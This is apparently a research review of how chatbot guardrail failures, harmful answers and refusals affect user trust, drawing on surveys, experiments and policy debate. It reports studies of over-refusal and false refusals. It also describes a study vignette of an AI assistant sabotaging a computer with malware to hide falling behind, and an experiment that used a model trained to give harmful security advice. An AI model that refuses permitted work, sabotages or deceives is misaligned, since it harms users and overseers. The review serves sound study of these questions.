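Industry analysts usually support this view with charts of downloads and market share, and few defend it as a general theory. Their main example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026, Grok flooded Musk's social network X with near-nude images of real people at users' request. Reuters reported in *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) that Grok's share of the American market grew that month. Kantrowitz, the journalist who first published the data, called Grok's path to success complicated in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026). Molla noted in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings* that the app became more popular while critics were calling for its removal.

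Sensor Tower, an app analytics firm, attributes the rise of Google's Gemini to its usefulness and ease of access. It also found that people spent a lot of time on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek despite concerns about data privacy. Those concerns did not involve a guardrail failure, so the DeepSeek finding is only loosely comparable.

The reasoning behind this view fits in a simple inequality. A user who weighs only their own interests stays with a product as long as

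benefit − (perceived chance of harm × size of harm) > value of the best alternative.

Suppose a chatbot is worth £20 a month to someone, and the best alternative is worth £15 after the trouble of switching. The user thinks there is a 1% chance each month of a failure that would cost £100, so the expected loss is £1 and the chatbot is still worth £19. After a scandal, the user raises that estimate to 3%, which lowers the chatbot's value to £17. The user trusts it less but keeps using it, because switching would be worthwhile only if the estimate rose above 5%.

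The inequality includes only harm to the user. In the Grok affair, the pictures harmed the people shown in them. The users who asked for the pictures got what they wanted, so they had no selfish reason to leave.

Usefulness is a less certain explanation for Grok's growth. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told Reuters he suspected that cross-promotion with X was the biggest reason. X put Grok on its navigation bar and bundled premium access with some subscriptions. If Elliott is right, promotion on a popular platform can keep a product growing through a scandal, and Grok's growth doesn't measure how much its users care about failures. Grok had also been growing for months before the outcry, and it might have grown faster without it.

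### Too much restriction costs more than occasional failure

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best-known version of this argument in a post on X on 14 October 2025. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health ..." (quoted in Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*). He added that OpenAI had since mitigated the serious problems and could safely relax most of the restrictions.

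OpenAI's plan for ChatGPT included more personality and, for verified adults, erotica, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults" (Axios, *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, 2025). Users had complained that ChatGPT had become less expressive and lost some of its charm (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again*, 2025). When critics attacked the plan, Altman replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025).

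Altman said the new freedoms would not "apply across the board" and that OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently (Storyboard18, *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*, 2025). That requires OpenAI to recognise who is in crisis. If it can't do so reliably, the looser rules will also apply to some of the people it means to protect.

Musk called efforts to stop sexual images made without consent an "excuse for censorship", according to *The Grok Nudify Controversy Is Another Example* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. His objection implies that the people who demand restrictions are dishonest, whereas Altman's implies that restrictions make a product less capable. Both motives and abilities matter to trust. But these images are a poor case for Musk's argument, because refusing to undress a stranger in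 a photograph is not a false refusal, and the stranger has far more at stake than the user who asked.

A better argument starts from how often each error occurs. Altman wrote about usefulness and enjoyment, but a false refusal could also cost trust, because the user learns that the product may let them down when they need it. The total cost of either kind of error is

number of errors × average loss of trust per error.

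In the earlier example of a product with a million chats a day, the guardrail made 4,995 false refusals and missed 50 harmful chats. A miss would have to reduce trust about 100 times as much as a false refusal for misses and false refusals to reduce trust equally in total.

That calculation leaves out publicity. Usually only the person who got a false refusal hears about it, but millions may read about a chatbot that helped a teenager plan a suicide. If each reader trusts the product slightly less, one miss could damage trust more than many thousands of false refusals. The view also assumes that users lose trust in the product after a false refusal, but some may not mind and just rephrase the question.

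Companies that market their models as safe also accept that refusals have drawbacks. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* warns that a model trained too heavily towards harmlessness may withhold information even when the request is harmless. Amodei and Altman could therefore agree that wrongly refusing and wrongly complying both reduce trust, and still disagree about where to set the threshold for refusal.

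### Users trust too much, so a fall can be a gain

Researchers who study calibrated trust favor appropriate trust over greater trust. Lee and See argued in 2004 that designers should aim for it, and the newer reliance metrics that Raees and Papangelis reviewed follow the same principle. On this view, a guardrail failure gives the user information that can correct excessive trust.

Losing trust after a guardrail failure helps users only if it brings their trust closer to the assistant's actual reliability. Suppose an assistant answers 90% of questions about medicines correctly, but a user treats it as 99% reliable. If a bad answer lowers the user's estimate to 85%, the gap between trust and reliability shrinks from 9 percentage points to 5. If the estimate falls to 50%, the gap grows to 40 points, and the user may ignore good advice about an overdose.

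So the view depends on users having trusted the product too much at first and then lowering their trust by roughly the right amount. A customer who stops believing a shop's chatbot about opening hours as well as refunds has overgeneralised. If the shop fixes the refund problem, the customer's new caution may soon be out of date.

The polls that Gioino cites seem to be only weak evidence against widespread overtrust. In one of them, most Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, but people can express doubt in a survey and still accept what a chatbot tells them. A poll about "AI" in general also can't measure whether someone trusts a particular chatbot too much on a particular subject.

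Relying on failures to correct users' trust also raises a moral objection. Learning from a failure may do little harm when the failure is a wrong opening time, but nobody should have to learn the limits of a chatbot from a harmful answer about medicine. If users trust a product too much, a clear warning or a visible source could correct them with less harm. A fall in trust may benefit the users who remain without helping the person the failure hurt.

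### Neither trust nor the market is enough, so the law must act

In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), written for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Allie Maloney argues that big companies' child-safety measures are largely voluntary, so a company can quietly drop them when they get in the way of growth. Maloney cites an account that large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Companies also have strong incentives to keep users engaged. Even if the large companies keep their promises, teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents knowing.

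If some users prefer a chatbot because it has weaker guardrails, competition rewards the less careful company, which reverses the commercial case for safety. Users may trust that chatbot completely, and their trust may make the harm worse.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a *duty of care*, which would require chatbot companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. Companies would also have to evaluate their chatbots' safety for minors and publish the results. The group hopes these rules would prevent harm and give families a clear way to sue if harm still occurs.

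Others would rely more on the courts. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (2026), Bhardwaj argues that American courts should hold the companies responsible for the harms their chatbots cause. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, argues that a company should be liable for its chatbot's advice if a human who gave the same advice would be. Gordon-Tapiero, in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, would treat a companion chatbot built to encourage dependence as a defective product, and says its maker should at least warn vulnerable users.

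All these proposals assume that a company will take more care if it has to pay for harm. Liability gives companies a financial reason to find and test for risks before release, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The physicist and AI safety advocate Max Tegmark thinks lawsuits could lead to requirements that companies test for specific harms before deployment, though he admits that this is narrower than the broad testing some people want. He hopes the cases will break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated", according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). In a poll described in The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, most American voters favoured expansive liability.

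AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* distinguishes two legal standards for liability. Under negligence, a company is liable if it failed to take reasonable care. What counts as reasonable depends on how foreseeable and serious the harm was and how burdensome the safeguards would have been. Under strict liability, the company is liable for certain harms however careful it was.

Suppose a safeguard costs $200,000 a year and would remove a 1% yearly chance of a $50 million harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, so a company that skips the safeguard looks negligent. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected harm would be only $50,000, and a court might decide that skipping the safeguard was reasonable. The victim would then get compensation under strict liability but not under negligence. The safeguard would cost the company more than it saved under either rule, so strict liability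 changes who bears the loss but not necessarily what a company does to prevent it.

Liability also depends on the company being able to pay. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over harm to teenagers, and Maloney expects its technology to still be used under licence. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that can't pay for the worst harm has less reason to prevent it than the theory assumes, which strengthens the case for testing before release.

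### The reply from user responsibility and free speech

De Vynck's *Who takes responsibility for AI?* describes lawsuits in the United States and abroad over who is responsible for a chatbot's output. A chatbot company can answer that the user who misuses the tool is responsible. Someone who tricks a model into explaining how to build a weapon, or asks it for a naked picture of a colleague, has made a choice. The company can't watch over every use, and blaming it for all of them would let the wrongdoer off lightly.

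This argument works better for deliberate misuse than for most of the other cases. The customer with the sofa used the shop's chatbot as the shop had invited him to. A teenager who confides in a chatbot for months isn't misusing it in the same sense as a person trying to build a weapon. Even when misuse is deliberate, courts can punish the user and still consider whether the company ignored an obvious precaution.

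The free-speech group FIRE objects to using the law to crack down on AI. FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* points out that people use chatbots to share thoughts, test ideas and explore language. If a company risks a lawsuit whenever a conversation goes badly, it may stop its chatbot from discussing suicide, drugs or violence with anyone, including novelists and grieving parents.

A plausible reason for this is that users can sue over a harmful answer much more easily than over a chatbot's refusal to answer a harmless question. In the earlier example, a stricter threshold prevented 40 misses a day and added 4,995 false refusals. If each miss costs the company $10,000 in expected damages, the stricter threshold saves it $400,000 a day. The company would make the change even if each added refusal cost the user $100 in lost help, or nearly $500,000 a day in total, unless enough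 of those users stopped paying.

Supporters of liability can answer that MacCarthy's test would hold a chatbot to the same standard as a human adviser, not a stricter one. They can also point out that the duty Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes covers harm to minors, while FIRE is defending the freedom of adults. Lawmakers could in principle satisfy both if companies can tell teenagers from adults without making every adult prove their age.

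### Which views can be true together

Differences in who the customer is and who is harmed explain some of the disagreement. Business customers may pay extra for safe models because failures harm them, while ordinary users keep using a useful chatbot whose failures mostly hurt other people. If so, Amodei's sales pitch and the analysts' charts could both be right.

The claim that users stay after failures also supports the case for liability, because if scandals don't drive customers away, companies need some other reason to prevent harm. Liability can in turn make safety commercially worthwhile, since a company that expects to pay damages saves money by preventing harm. Rolfes lists both legal liability and lost trust as consequences of failure.

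People who want better-calibrated trust can accept any of these claims about the market, because they are judging whether a fall in trust is good for users, not how large it is or how much it harms the company. They disagree with companies that treat every fall as damage to repair, because some falls bring users' trust closer to how reliable the product is.

Other disagreements are real. The claim that failures drive most users away contradicts the claim that they do the company almost no harm, if both are about the same customers and the same kind of failure. Companies also have to decide whether a miss or a false refusal does more harm.

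### The questions that divide them

- How far does trust fall after a failure, and does it spread to other products? A large fall that stays with one company rewards its safer rivals. If trust falls across the whole industry, careful companies pay for careless ones and have less to gain from being careful.
- Do false refusals cost more trust than misses? The answer needs both the loss per error and the number of people who hear about it.
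- Does trust repair work? If an apology is enough, a company can survive failures without fixing them, and users may return to trusting a product that is still unsafe.
- Do users leave? People who complain and stay put little financial pressure on a company, unless they also stop using it for the tasks that matter most.
- Who pays for the harm? It may be the user, the deployer, the developer, an insurer or a stranger who never opened the app. The less of it falls on the companies that control the guardrails, the stronger the case for making them liable.

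## How far trust falls after a failure and whether it spreads

Users who notice a chatbot's mistakes often say they trust it as much as before. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and early January 2025. Of the 187 who had used a language model, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor fall and 31% a significant loss. The survey used ChatGPT as its example and asked about false answers in general, not only those a guardrail should have stopped.

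The 49% probably includes people with very different experiences. Some had little trust to lose ("I was very skeptical from the beginning," one wrote). Others may never have encountered a hallucination, since 18% of users said they hadn't and 14% weren't sure. Some already varied their trust by task. One participant trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be right.

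The 31% are an equally mixed group. Some participants described a gradual decline over time. At least two seem to have first learned about hallucinations from the example in the survey, which would mean the survey caused part of the fall it recorded. One of them wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure."

Few participants described using ChatGPT less. One had gone back to Google for information, while another had become suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. Most said they checked its answers, 38% always and 51% depending on the situation. These findings all rely on participants' memory, because nobody had measured their trust before they encountered a hallucination.

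### When looking for faults raises trust

In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured trust before and after 254 people in the United States tested a chatbot for problematic, questionable or unfair answers. Participants chose their own questions, held 551 conversations and flagged anything they thought was wrong. Overall, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found a problem.

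In the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, many participants expected to find problems with the chatbot but didn't. Participants often treated the session as a personal audit, looking for political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts, and the chatbot passed if nothing went obviously wrong. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb passes that test but may still have subtler biases. A professional tone, quick replies and the mere presence of citations also made the chatbot seem reliable.

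Some of the rise may have come from using a chatbot that worked well. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people who were not looking for faults rated their trust in a chatbot they had just used at 3.85 out of 5. Before the study, they had rated their trust in automation in general at 3.57. The two ratings compare one product with a whole category, so they are only a rough guide to how ordinary use affects trust.

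Tolsdorf and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to flag problems. The users whose trust could fall furthest may therefore be the least likely to notice a failure. Participants decided for themselves what to flag, so the study covers many kinds of perceived problems, not confirmed guardrail failures.

### Following advice without trusting it

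A fall in trust doesn't always change what people do. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people who weren't security professionals to set up a work laptop with a chatbot's help. The tasks, given in varying orders, were to choose a password, configure a firewall, install antivirus software, decide whether to encrypt the drive and set the screen lock. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice on each person's first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give harmful advice, such as using a three-letter password or turning off the screen lock.

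The experiment imitated an attack on a company's chatbot, so it resembles a safety failure more closely than most trust experiments do. However, it had no guardrail to block the bad advice.

Participants trusted the good chatbot on 34 tasks and distrusted it on 8. They trusted the bad one on 11 tasks and distrusted it on 17. The share of tasks on which they trusted the chatbot therefore fell from 81% to 39%, yet they carried out the bad advice on 16 of 30 tasks, or 53%. (The paper also reports that eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. That would make at least 20 tasks, so the real figure may be higher.)

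Some people complied because they didn't know what else to do. One wrote, "I have no experience with firewall configuration, so I followed the instructions," and added that they had little confidence in the instructions. Participants were better at rejecting bad advice on familiar subjects. Five of the six who got the bad screen-lock advice distrusted the chatbot, compared with two of the six who were wrongly advised to run several antivirus programs at once, which can sound like extra protection.

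Trust also depended on whether the chatbot gave correct directions for navigating Windows. One participant refused to follow its advice to disable the screen lock, but still rated it higher than on the previous task. Judging from the chat log, this seems to be because the chatbot had correctly explained where to find the setting.

The laptops had no internet access, so participants couldn't check the advice, and they were instructed to act on it. Both probably increased compliance. The researchers also used people's actions to help decide whether a middling rating counted as trust or distrust, which makes trust and behaviour look more closely linked than they were.

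### Which failures users report

In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied which problems people complain about when using chatbots. They collected 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, posted on Reddit between November 2022 and June 2025. They used a language model to extract reports of problems and sort them into seven categories devised by the US standards agency NIST. On a sample of 200 entries, the model's categories matched those of human coders 87% of the time.

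| Category | Share of reports | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 58.4% | False facts, inconsistent performance, misunderstood requests |
| Accountable and transparent | 16.4% | Confusing features, a misleadingly human manner |
| Secure and resilient | 9.3% | Outages, tricks that bypass safety rules |
| Safe | 6.4% | Dangerous advice, emotional dependence, inappropriate content |
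| Fair | 4.5% | Stereotypes, unequal treatment |
| Privacy | 3.9% | Unwanted use or storage of personal data |
| Explainable | 1.2% | Unclear reasons for an answer |

Reliability problems got about nine times as many reports as safety problems. Guardrail failures have no category of their own, so the 6.4% figure does not measure their share. When a user tricks a chatbot into a forbidden answer, the report may fall under security. A false refusal could count as a safety problem, because that category includes moderation, or as a reliability problem, because the chatbot failed to do the task.

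The shares also don't measure how much trust users lost over each problem. A Reddit user may complain daily about wrong answers and still depend on the chatbot, while someone who got dangerous advice may leave without posting. Some users liked the failures. One was amused by how easily DeepSeek's guardrails failed, and another considered it a feature that Mistral would write gore.

### Why one failure moves people differently

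A simple model of learning can explain much of this variation. It treats a user's existing opinion of a chatbot as if it came from a certain number of past uses, then adds the new experience:

new estimate = (expected failure rate × past uses + new failures) ÷ (past uses + new uses).

Suppose Ana and Ben both expect a chatbot to fail 1% of the time. Ana bases this on the equivalent of 100 past uses, and Ben on the equivalent of only 10. Each then uses the chatbot ten more times and sees one failure.

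- Ana's new estimate is (1 + 1) ÷ (100 + 10), or about 1.8%.
- Ben's is (0.1 + 1) ÷ (10 + 10), or 5.5%.

Ana might report in a survey that her trust has barely changed, while Ben reports a significant loss. Both answers are reasonable, because Ben had much less evidence that the failure was unusual. If both then use the chatbot 90 more times without a failure, their estimates of the failure rate both return to 1%.

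Under the same model, trust could also rise after a failure. Suppose a sceptic expects the chatbot to fail 20% of the time, as if they had already seen two failures in ten uses. If it then fails once in ten more uses, the sceptic's estimate falls to (2 + 1) ÷ (10 + 10), or 15%. This may have happened to some participants in Tolsdorf and colleagues' study who found a problem but had expected to find more.

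A failure lowers trust only if the user notices it. If Ben doesn't realise that the bad answer was bad, he counts ten successes and lowers his estimate of the failure rate to 0.5%. In the security experiment, some participants who followed harmful advice gave the chatbot the highest possible score for trustworthiness.

### Severity and bad faith

The model counts every failure equally, but people care about how much harm a failure does. Suppose Ana thinks a chatbot gives bad answers 1% of the time and that each one costs her about £10, so she expects to lose 10p per use. Then the chatbot gives her tax advice that costs her £1,000. Her estimate of the failure rate rises only to 1.8%. But if she now thinks any failure could cost £1,000, her expected loss rises to £18 per use, and nearly all of that increase comes from the size of the harm.

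Signs of bad faith cause a different problem by making users doubt their past evidence. If Ana learns that the company hid earlier failures, she may wonder how many of her 100 good experiences were good. If she now gives them only the weight of ten uses, the same single failure raises her estimate to 5.5%, like Ben's. The survey participant who came to doubt every answer AI had ever given seems to have reasoned similarly, although nobody had deceived them.

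Bad faith may also affect more subjects than a lack of skill does. A chatbot that is bad at dates may still be good at recipes, but a company willing to mislead customers about one subject might mislead them about any other, and users can't easily check for that by testing the chatbot.

These are reasons to expect a failure of integrity to reduce trust more than a failure of ability does. To test this properly, researchers would show people the same harmful answer, tell some that it was an honest error and others that the company had known about it, and compare their trust. The available studies only partly match this design.

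In the security experiment, the advice was deliberately harmful, but participants generally didn't treat it as sabotage. One thought the chatbot was maximising the time before the screen locked and "forgetting the security", a failure of ability rather than intent. Users may need outside information, such as a news report or leaked emails, before they attribute a wrong answer to bad faith.

People may also be slower to see wrongdoing when software causes the harm. *When Algorithms Fail* (2021) examined how consumers respond to brands after an algorithm's error causes harm. Sarial-Abi, one of the researchers, said in the Journal of Marketing's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021) that people are "more forgiving" of algorithms than of humans for failures in marketing. But a human error isn't necessarily dishonest, so this doesn't compare failures of integrity with failures of ability either.

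Even if bad faith lowers users' ratings more, their behaviour may not change accordingly. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. The researchers scored moral trust separately from performance trust, which a good test of integrity failures would also need to do. According to the title, the labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

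It is plausible but unproven that trust in chatbots falls further after failures of integrity than after mistakes. The two main sets of experiments on spillover can't show whether it does, because one tested mistakes, the other tested deliberate harm, and they measured different outcomes.

### Mistakes by one algorithm

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, on failures by government algorithms. In one study, 205 people read a news story, based on a real case, about Arkansas cutting a disabled woman's home care from 56 to 32 hours a week. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision and others that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations.

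People who had read about the algorithm gave the second algorithm 5.32, while those who had read about the person gave the second person 4.84. The researchers found similar gaps when they used stories about other benefits with a nationally representative sample and with people who had a background in technology. All three gaps were fairly small, at about a third of a standard deviation.

Longoni and colleagues call this *algorithmic transference*. They argue that it happens because people see algorithms as more alike than humans are. In a further study of 502 participants, similarity ratings were 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for human decision-makers. This difference statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected errors. The gap was about the same for participants who knew more about AI as for those who knew less.

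Two changes to the story removed the gap:

- When participants read that different contractors had trained the algorithms and that they had little in common, their rating for the second algorithm was 4.64 instead of 5.28. The rating for a second person was 4.45, so the remaining difference could easily be chance.
- When the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision, the rating was 4.30 instead of 5.39.

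In another study, people who were uncomfortable with new technology showed more transference.

The researchers also found that parents and pregnant participants were less willing to apply for family assistance if they had read about an algorithm's failure and their own state used an algorithm too. They averaged 3.97 on a scale where 7 meant unlikely to apply, compared with 2.93 for those who had read about a person's failure. Participants' expectation of errors accounted for only 0.31 of that 1.04-point gap. Some may not have wanted an algorithm to decide.

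People expected more errors from the second algorithm than from the second person, but these comparisons don't show how much reading about the failure raised those expectations, because every group had read about one.

### Deliberate harm by one AI

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) compared a harmful act with a neutral one. In its first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In the harmful version, the assistant downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and the download disrupted colleagues' work. In the neutral version, it downloaded ordinary software and everyone carried on as usual.

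Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to behave immorally, such as by doing something illegal against orders. They also answered the same question about either chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 participants answered questions about all AIs and all humans.

| Group rated (1–7, higher means more likely to act immorally) | After neutral act | After harmful act | Difference |
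|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, one assistant's misconduct damaged the reputation of both chatbots and humans, and the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance. In the second, it damaged the reputation of AIs but not noticeably that of humans, which is the "double standard" in the title.

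After allowing for the other factors, the harmful act explained about 13% of the variation in the group ratings in the first experiment and 6% in the second (partial eta squared). The difference between AIs and humans explained about 4% in the second experiment. Ezal's own rating rose by 2.79 points when Ezal was an AI, and about two-fifths of that increase carried over to the ratings of AIs in general.

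Participants may have been learning sensibly from unequal evidence, although the name "double standard" suggests unfairness. They had met many humans, so they learned almost nothing new about people from one bad human assistant. They knew far less about AIs, which puts them in Ben's position rather than Ana's. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people lack the experience to form stable views of AI. Even after the harmful act, participants rated AIs as less likely than humans to behave immorally.

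The second experiment also gave the assistant a name, used broader groups, and had everyone rate both AIs and humans. Any of these changes might explain why the damage no longer spread from one human to the rest.

### Would a rival chatbot suffer?

Both sets of experiments provide little evidence about real users of rival products. Participants read short stories about systems they had never used, and nobody chose between named chatbots. Longoni and colleagues measured expected errors and willingness to apply for public services, while Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgements. A chatbot that sabotages a computer to avoid work is also very different from one that gives a customer the wrong refund policy.

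Spillover should affect potential customers more than established ones, because someone who already uses both ChatGPT and Claude, for example, has their own evidence about each. Neither set of experiments tested this. Suppose Ana and Ben hear that a chatbot failed once in ten uses, and they give that evidence a quarter of its normal weight when judging a rival, so it counts as 0.25 failures in 2.5 uses. Both had estimated that the rival fails 1% of the time, Ana after using it 100 times and Ben after using it ten times. Ana's estimate rises to 1.2%, and Ben's rises to 2.8%.

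The Reddit data give some reason to think that experienced users distinguish between chatbots. Li, Ma and colleagues found more safety complaints about ChatGPT, more privacy complaints about Gemini, and more security and stability complaints about Claude than chance would predict. If users see the products as different, the finding about separate contractors suggests that a failure in one should damage trust in the others less. But Reddit users are often enthusiasts, and someone who has barely used a chatbot may think of them all as "AI". The national polls covered in a later section, which ask about AI as a whole, can't separate these two groups.

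To find out whether one product's failure helps or hurts safer rivals, researchers would need to track the same people's trust in and use of several named products before and after a real incident.

Sometimes spillover is justified. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies get their algorithms from various suppliers, so an error in one state's algorithm is little evidence of errors in another's. Chatbots from different shops, however, may run on the same developer's model. If the model itself caused the furniture shop's false refund promise, a customer would be right to trust the pharmacy's assistant a little less too. If the shop had instead loaded an out-of-date returns policy, the failure would be no reason to doubt the pharmacy's assistant. Customers usually can't tell which happened.

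## Whether refusals cost more trust than harmful or false answers

People who have just read a chatbot's reply tend to be more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal, even though they rate false answers as less accurate than true ones. Their opinion of the chatbot as a whole changes much less. The main experiments compare refusals with false or harmless answers, so it remains unclear how a refusal compares with an answer that hurts somebody.

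### Refusals compared with false answers

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, along with an AI system's replies. The questions covered everyday subjects, such as whether to wash chicken before cooking it. For each question, the researchers prepared a true answer, a false answer and a refusal that read "I'm unable to answer that question."

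One group saw nine true answers, nine false ones and no refusals. Two groups each saw eight true answers, eight false ones and two refusals, and another two each saw seven true answers, seven false ones and four refusals. In one group of each pair, the refusals included a reason, either that the system had found too little information or that the information conflicted. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

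| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason made rare refusals more acceptable, but people still liked them much less than false answers. For frequent refusals, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

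Participants rated the accuracy of true answers at about 3.9 out of 5 and of false ones at about 3.1. They could partly tell the two apart, but 3.1 is slightly above the middle of the scale, so many of them half believed the false answers. Preferring those answers to no answer is more reasonable than it would be if participants had known they were false.

At the end, participants rated the whole system on 13 items, including whether it was trustworthy, reliable and competent, and whether they intended to use it. The system that never refused scored only 0.09 points higher than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This rating was the closest the experiment came to measuring trust, and it suggests that people can dislike a refusal without thinking much less of the product. However, the score combines trust with likeability and usefulness, and the session lasted only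 about 17 minutes.

People who strongly dislike uncertainty were an exception, rating the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that refused. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so the users who most dislike refusals may be among those who most need them.

Nahar and colleagues also asked whether occasional refusals would make a system seem more careful and its other answers more believable. They didn't, and participants were right not to draw that conclusion, because half of the answers were false in every group, whether or not the system sometimes refused. A better system would refuse mainly when it was about to be wrong. If all four refusals had replaced false answers, 9 of the remaining 14 answers (64%) would have been true. Users might learn to trust such a system more, but this experiment couldn't test that.

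### Refusals on ethical grounds

The refusals in that experiment were for lack of knowledge. Refusals on ethical grounds, which include most safety refusals, seem to annoy people more. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors read two models' replies to a prompt and choose the better one or declare a tie. Ordinary replies won 36% of their contests, refusals for technical reasons 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds 8%. Against an ordinary reply, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical ones 4%.

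Before analyzing the votes, Pasch gave reasons why either ethical or technical refusals might fare worse. An ethical refusal might make a model look responsible, while a technical one reveals a weakness. But an ethical refusal can also imply that the user asked for something shameful. The votes fit the second explanation better. Voters were more forgiving when the prompt was plainly sensitive, such as a request for something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the user's request.

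Chatbot Arena is a hard test for a refusal because voters see another reply alongside it, whereas someone using a single product can't see the answer they might have had. Even so, the gap between 16% and 8% suggests that Nahar and colleagues' results may understate how much people dislike safety refusals.

Current models mostly refuse on ethical grounds, the kind of refusal these voters liked least. Li and colleagues tested 16 models with harmful prompts and found that 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, 6% cited a policy, 1% cited a lack of ability, and 23% gave no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason 92% of the time.

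A refusal that gives no reason is probably worse than one that does. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared several styles of refusal, for both technical limits and policy restrictions. Participants found brief refusals without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful and appropriate. They generally liked refusals that steered them towards something else.

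### The wording of a refusal and the user's motive

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied the user's motive as well as the chatbot's reply. They gave 480 people in the United States eight requests each and collected ratings of all 3,840 replies. Every request looked innocent by itself, but came with a role that supplied the motive. For example, a participant asking how to make fire without matches might play a camper or a criminal who wants to burn evidence. Each participant played four innocent roles and four malicious ones.

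The chatbot replied in one of five ways:

- Full compliance: a complete and specific answer.
- Partial compliance: general information with the usable details left out and no mention of a refusal.
- Redirection: a refusal with an offer of related information.
- Explained refusal: a refusal with a reason.
- Direct refusal: a refusal and nothing more.

For about half the participants, the chatbot fully answered the innocent requests and used the other four replies for the malicious ones. For the rest, it did the reverse. The table shows how ratings changed compared with full compliance, on scales from 1 to 7.

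| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −1.21 | −0.94 | +1.11 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −2.19 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.25 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.98 | −2.63 | +2.85 |

Partial compliance reduced satisfaction about 60% less than a direct refusal did, and increased frustration about 60% less. Redirection did no better than an explained refusal in this study, although participants in the earlier study had liked it.

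Participants preferred full compliance even when they were playing someone malicious, and motive alone explained almost none of the variation in ratings. The best predictor was how closely the reply matched participants' expectations of what the chatbot should share. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because participants rated the reply and its match to their expectations moments apart, and someone who is pleased with a reply will probably rate both highly.

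The summed coefficients from Zheng and colleagues' regression indicate that people in innocent roles reacted worse to refusals than people in malicious ones, although the paper concludes the opposite. The error arises because the regression includes the motive, the reply and whether the guardrail acted correctly. The first two fully determine the third, so the coefficients have a clear meaning only when summed. Compared with a full answer to the same kind of request, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.94 points for innocent requests and 2.95 for malicious ones. Partial compliance lowered it by 1.56 and 1.25 points, respectively. A direct false refusal therefore seems to lower satisfaction by about one point more than a direct refusal of someone with bad intentions.

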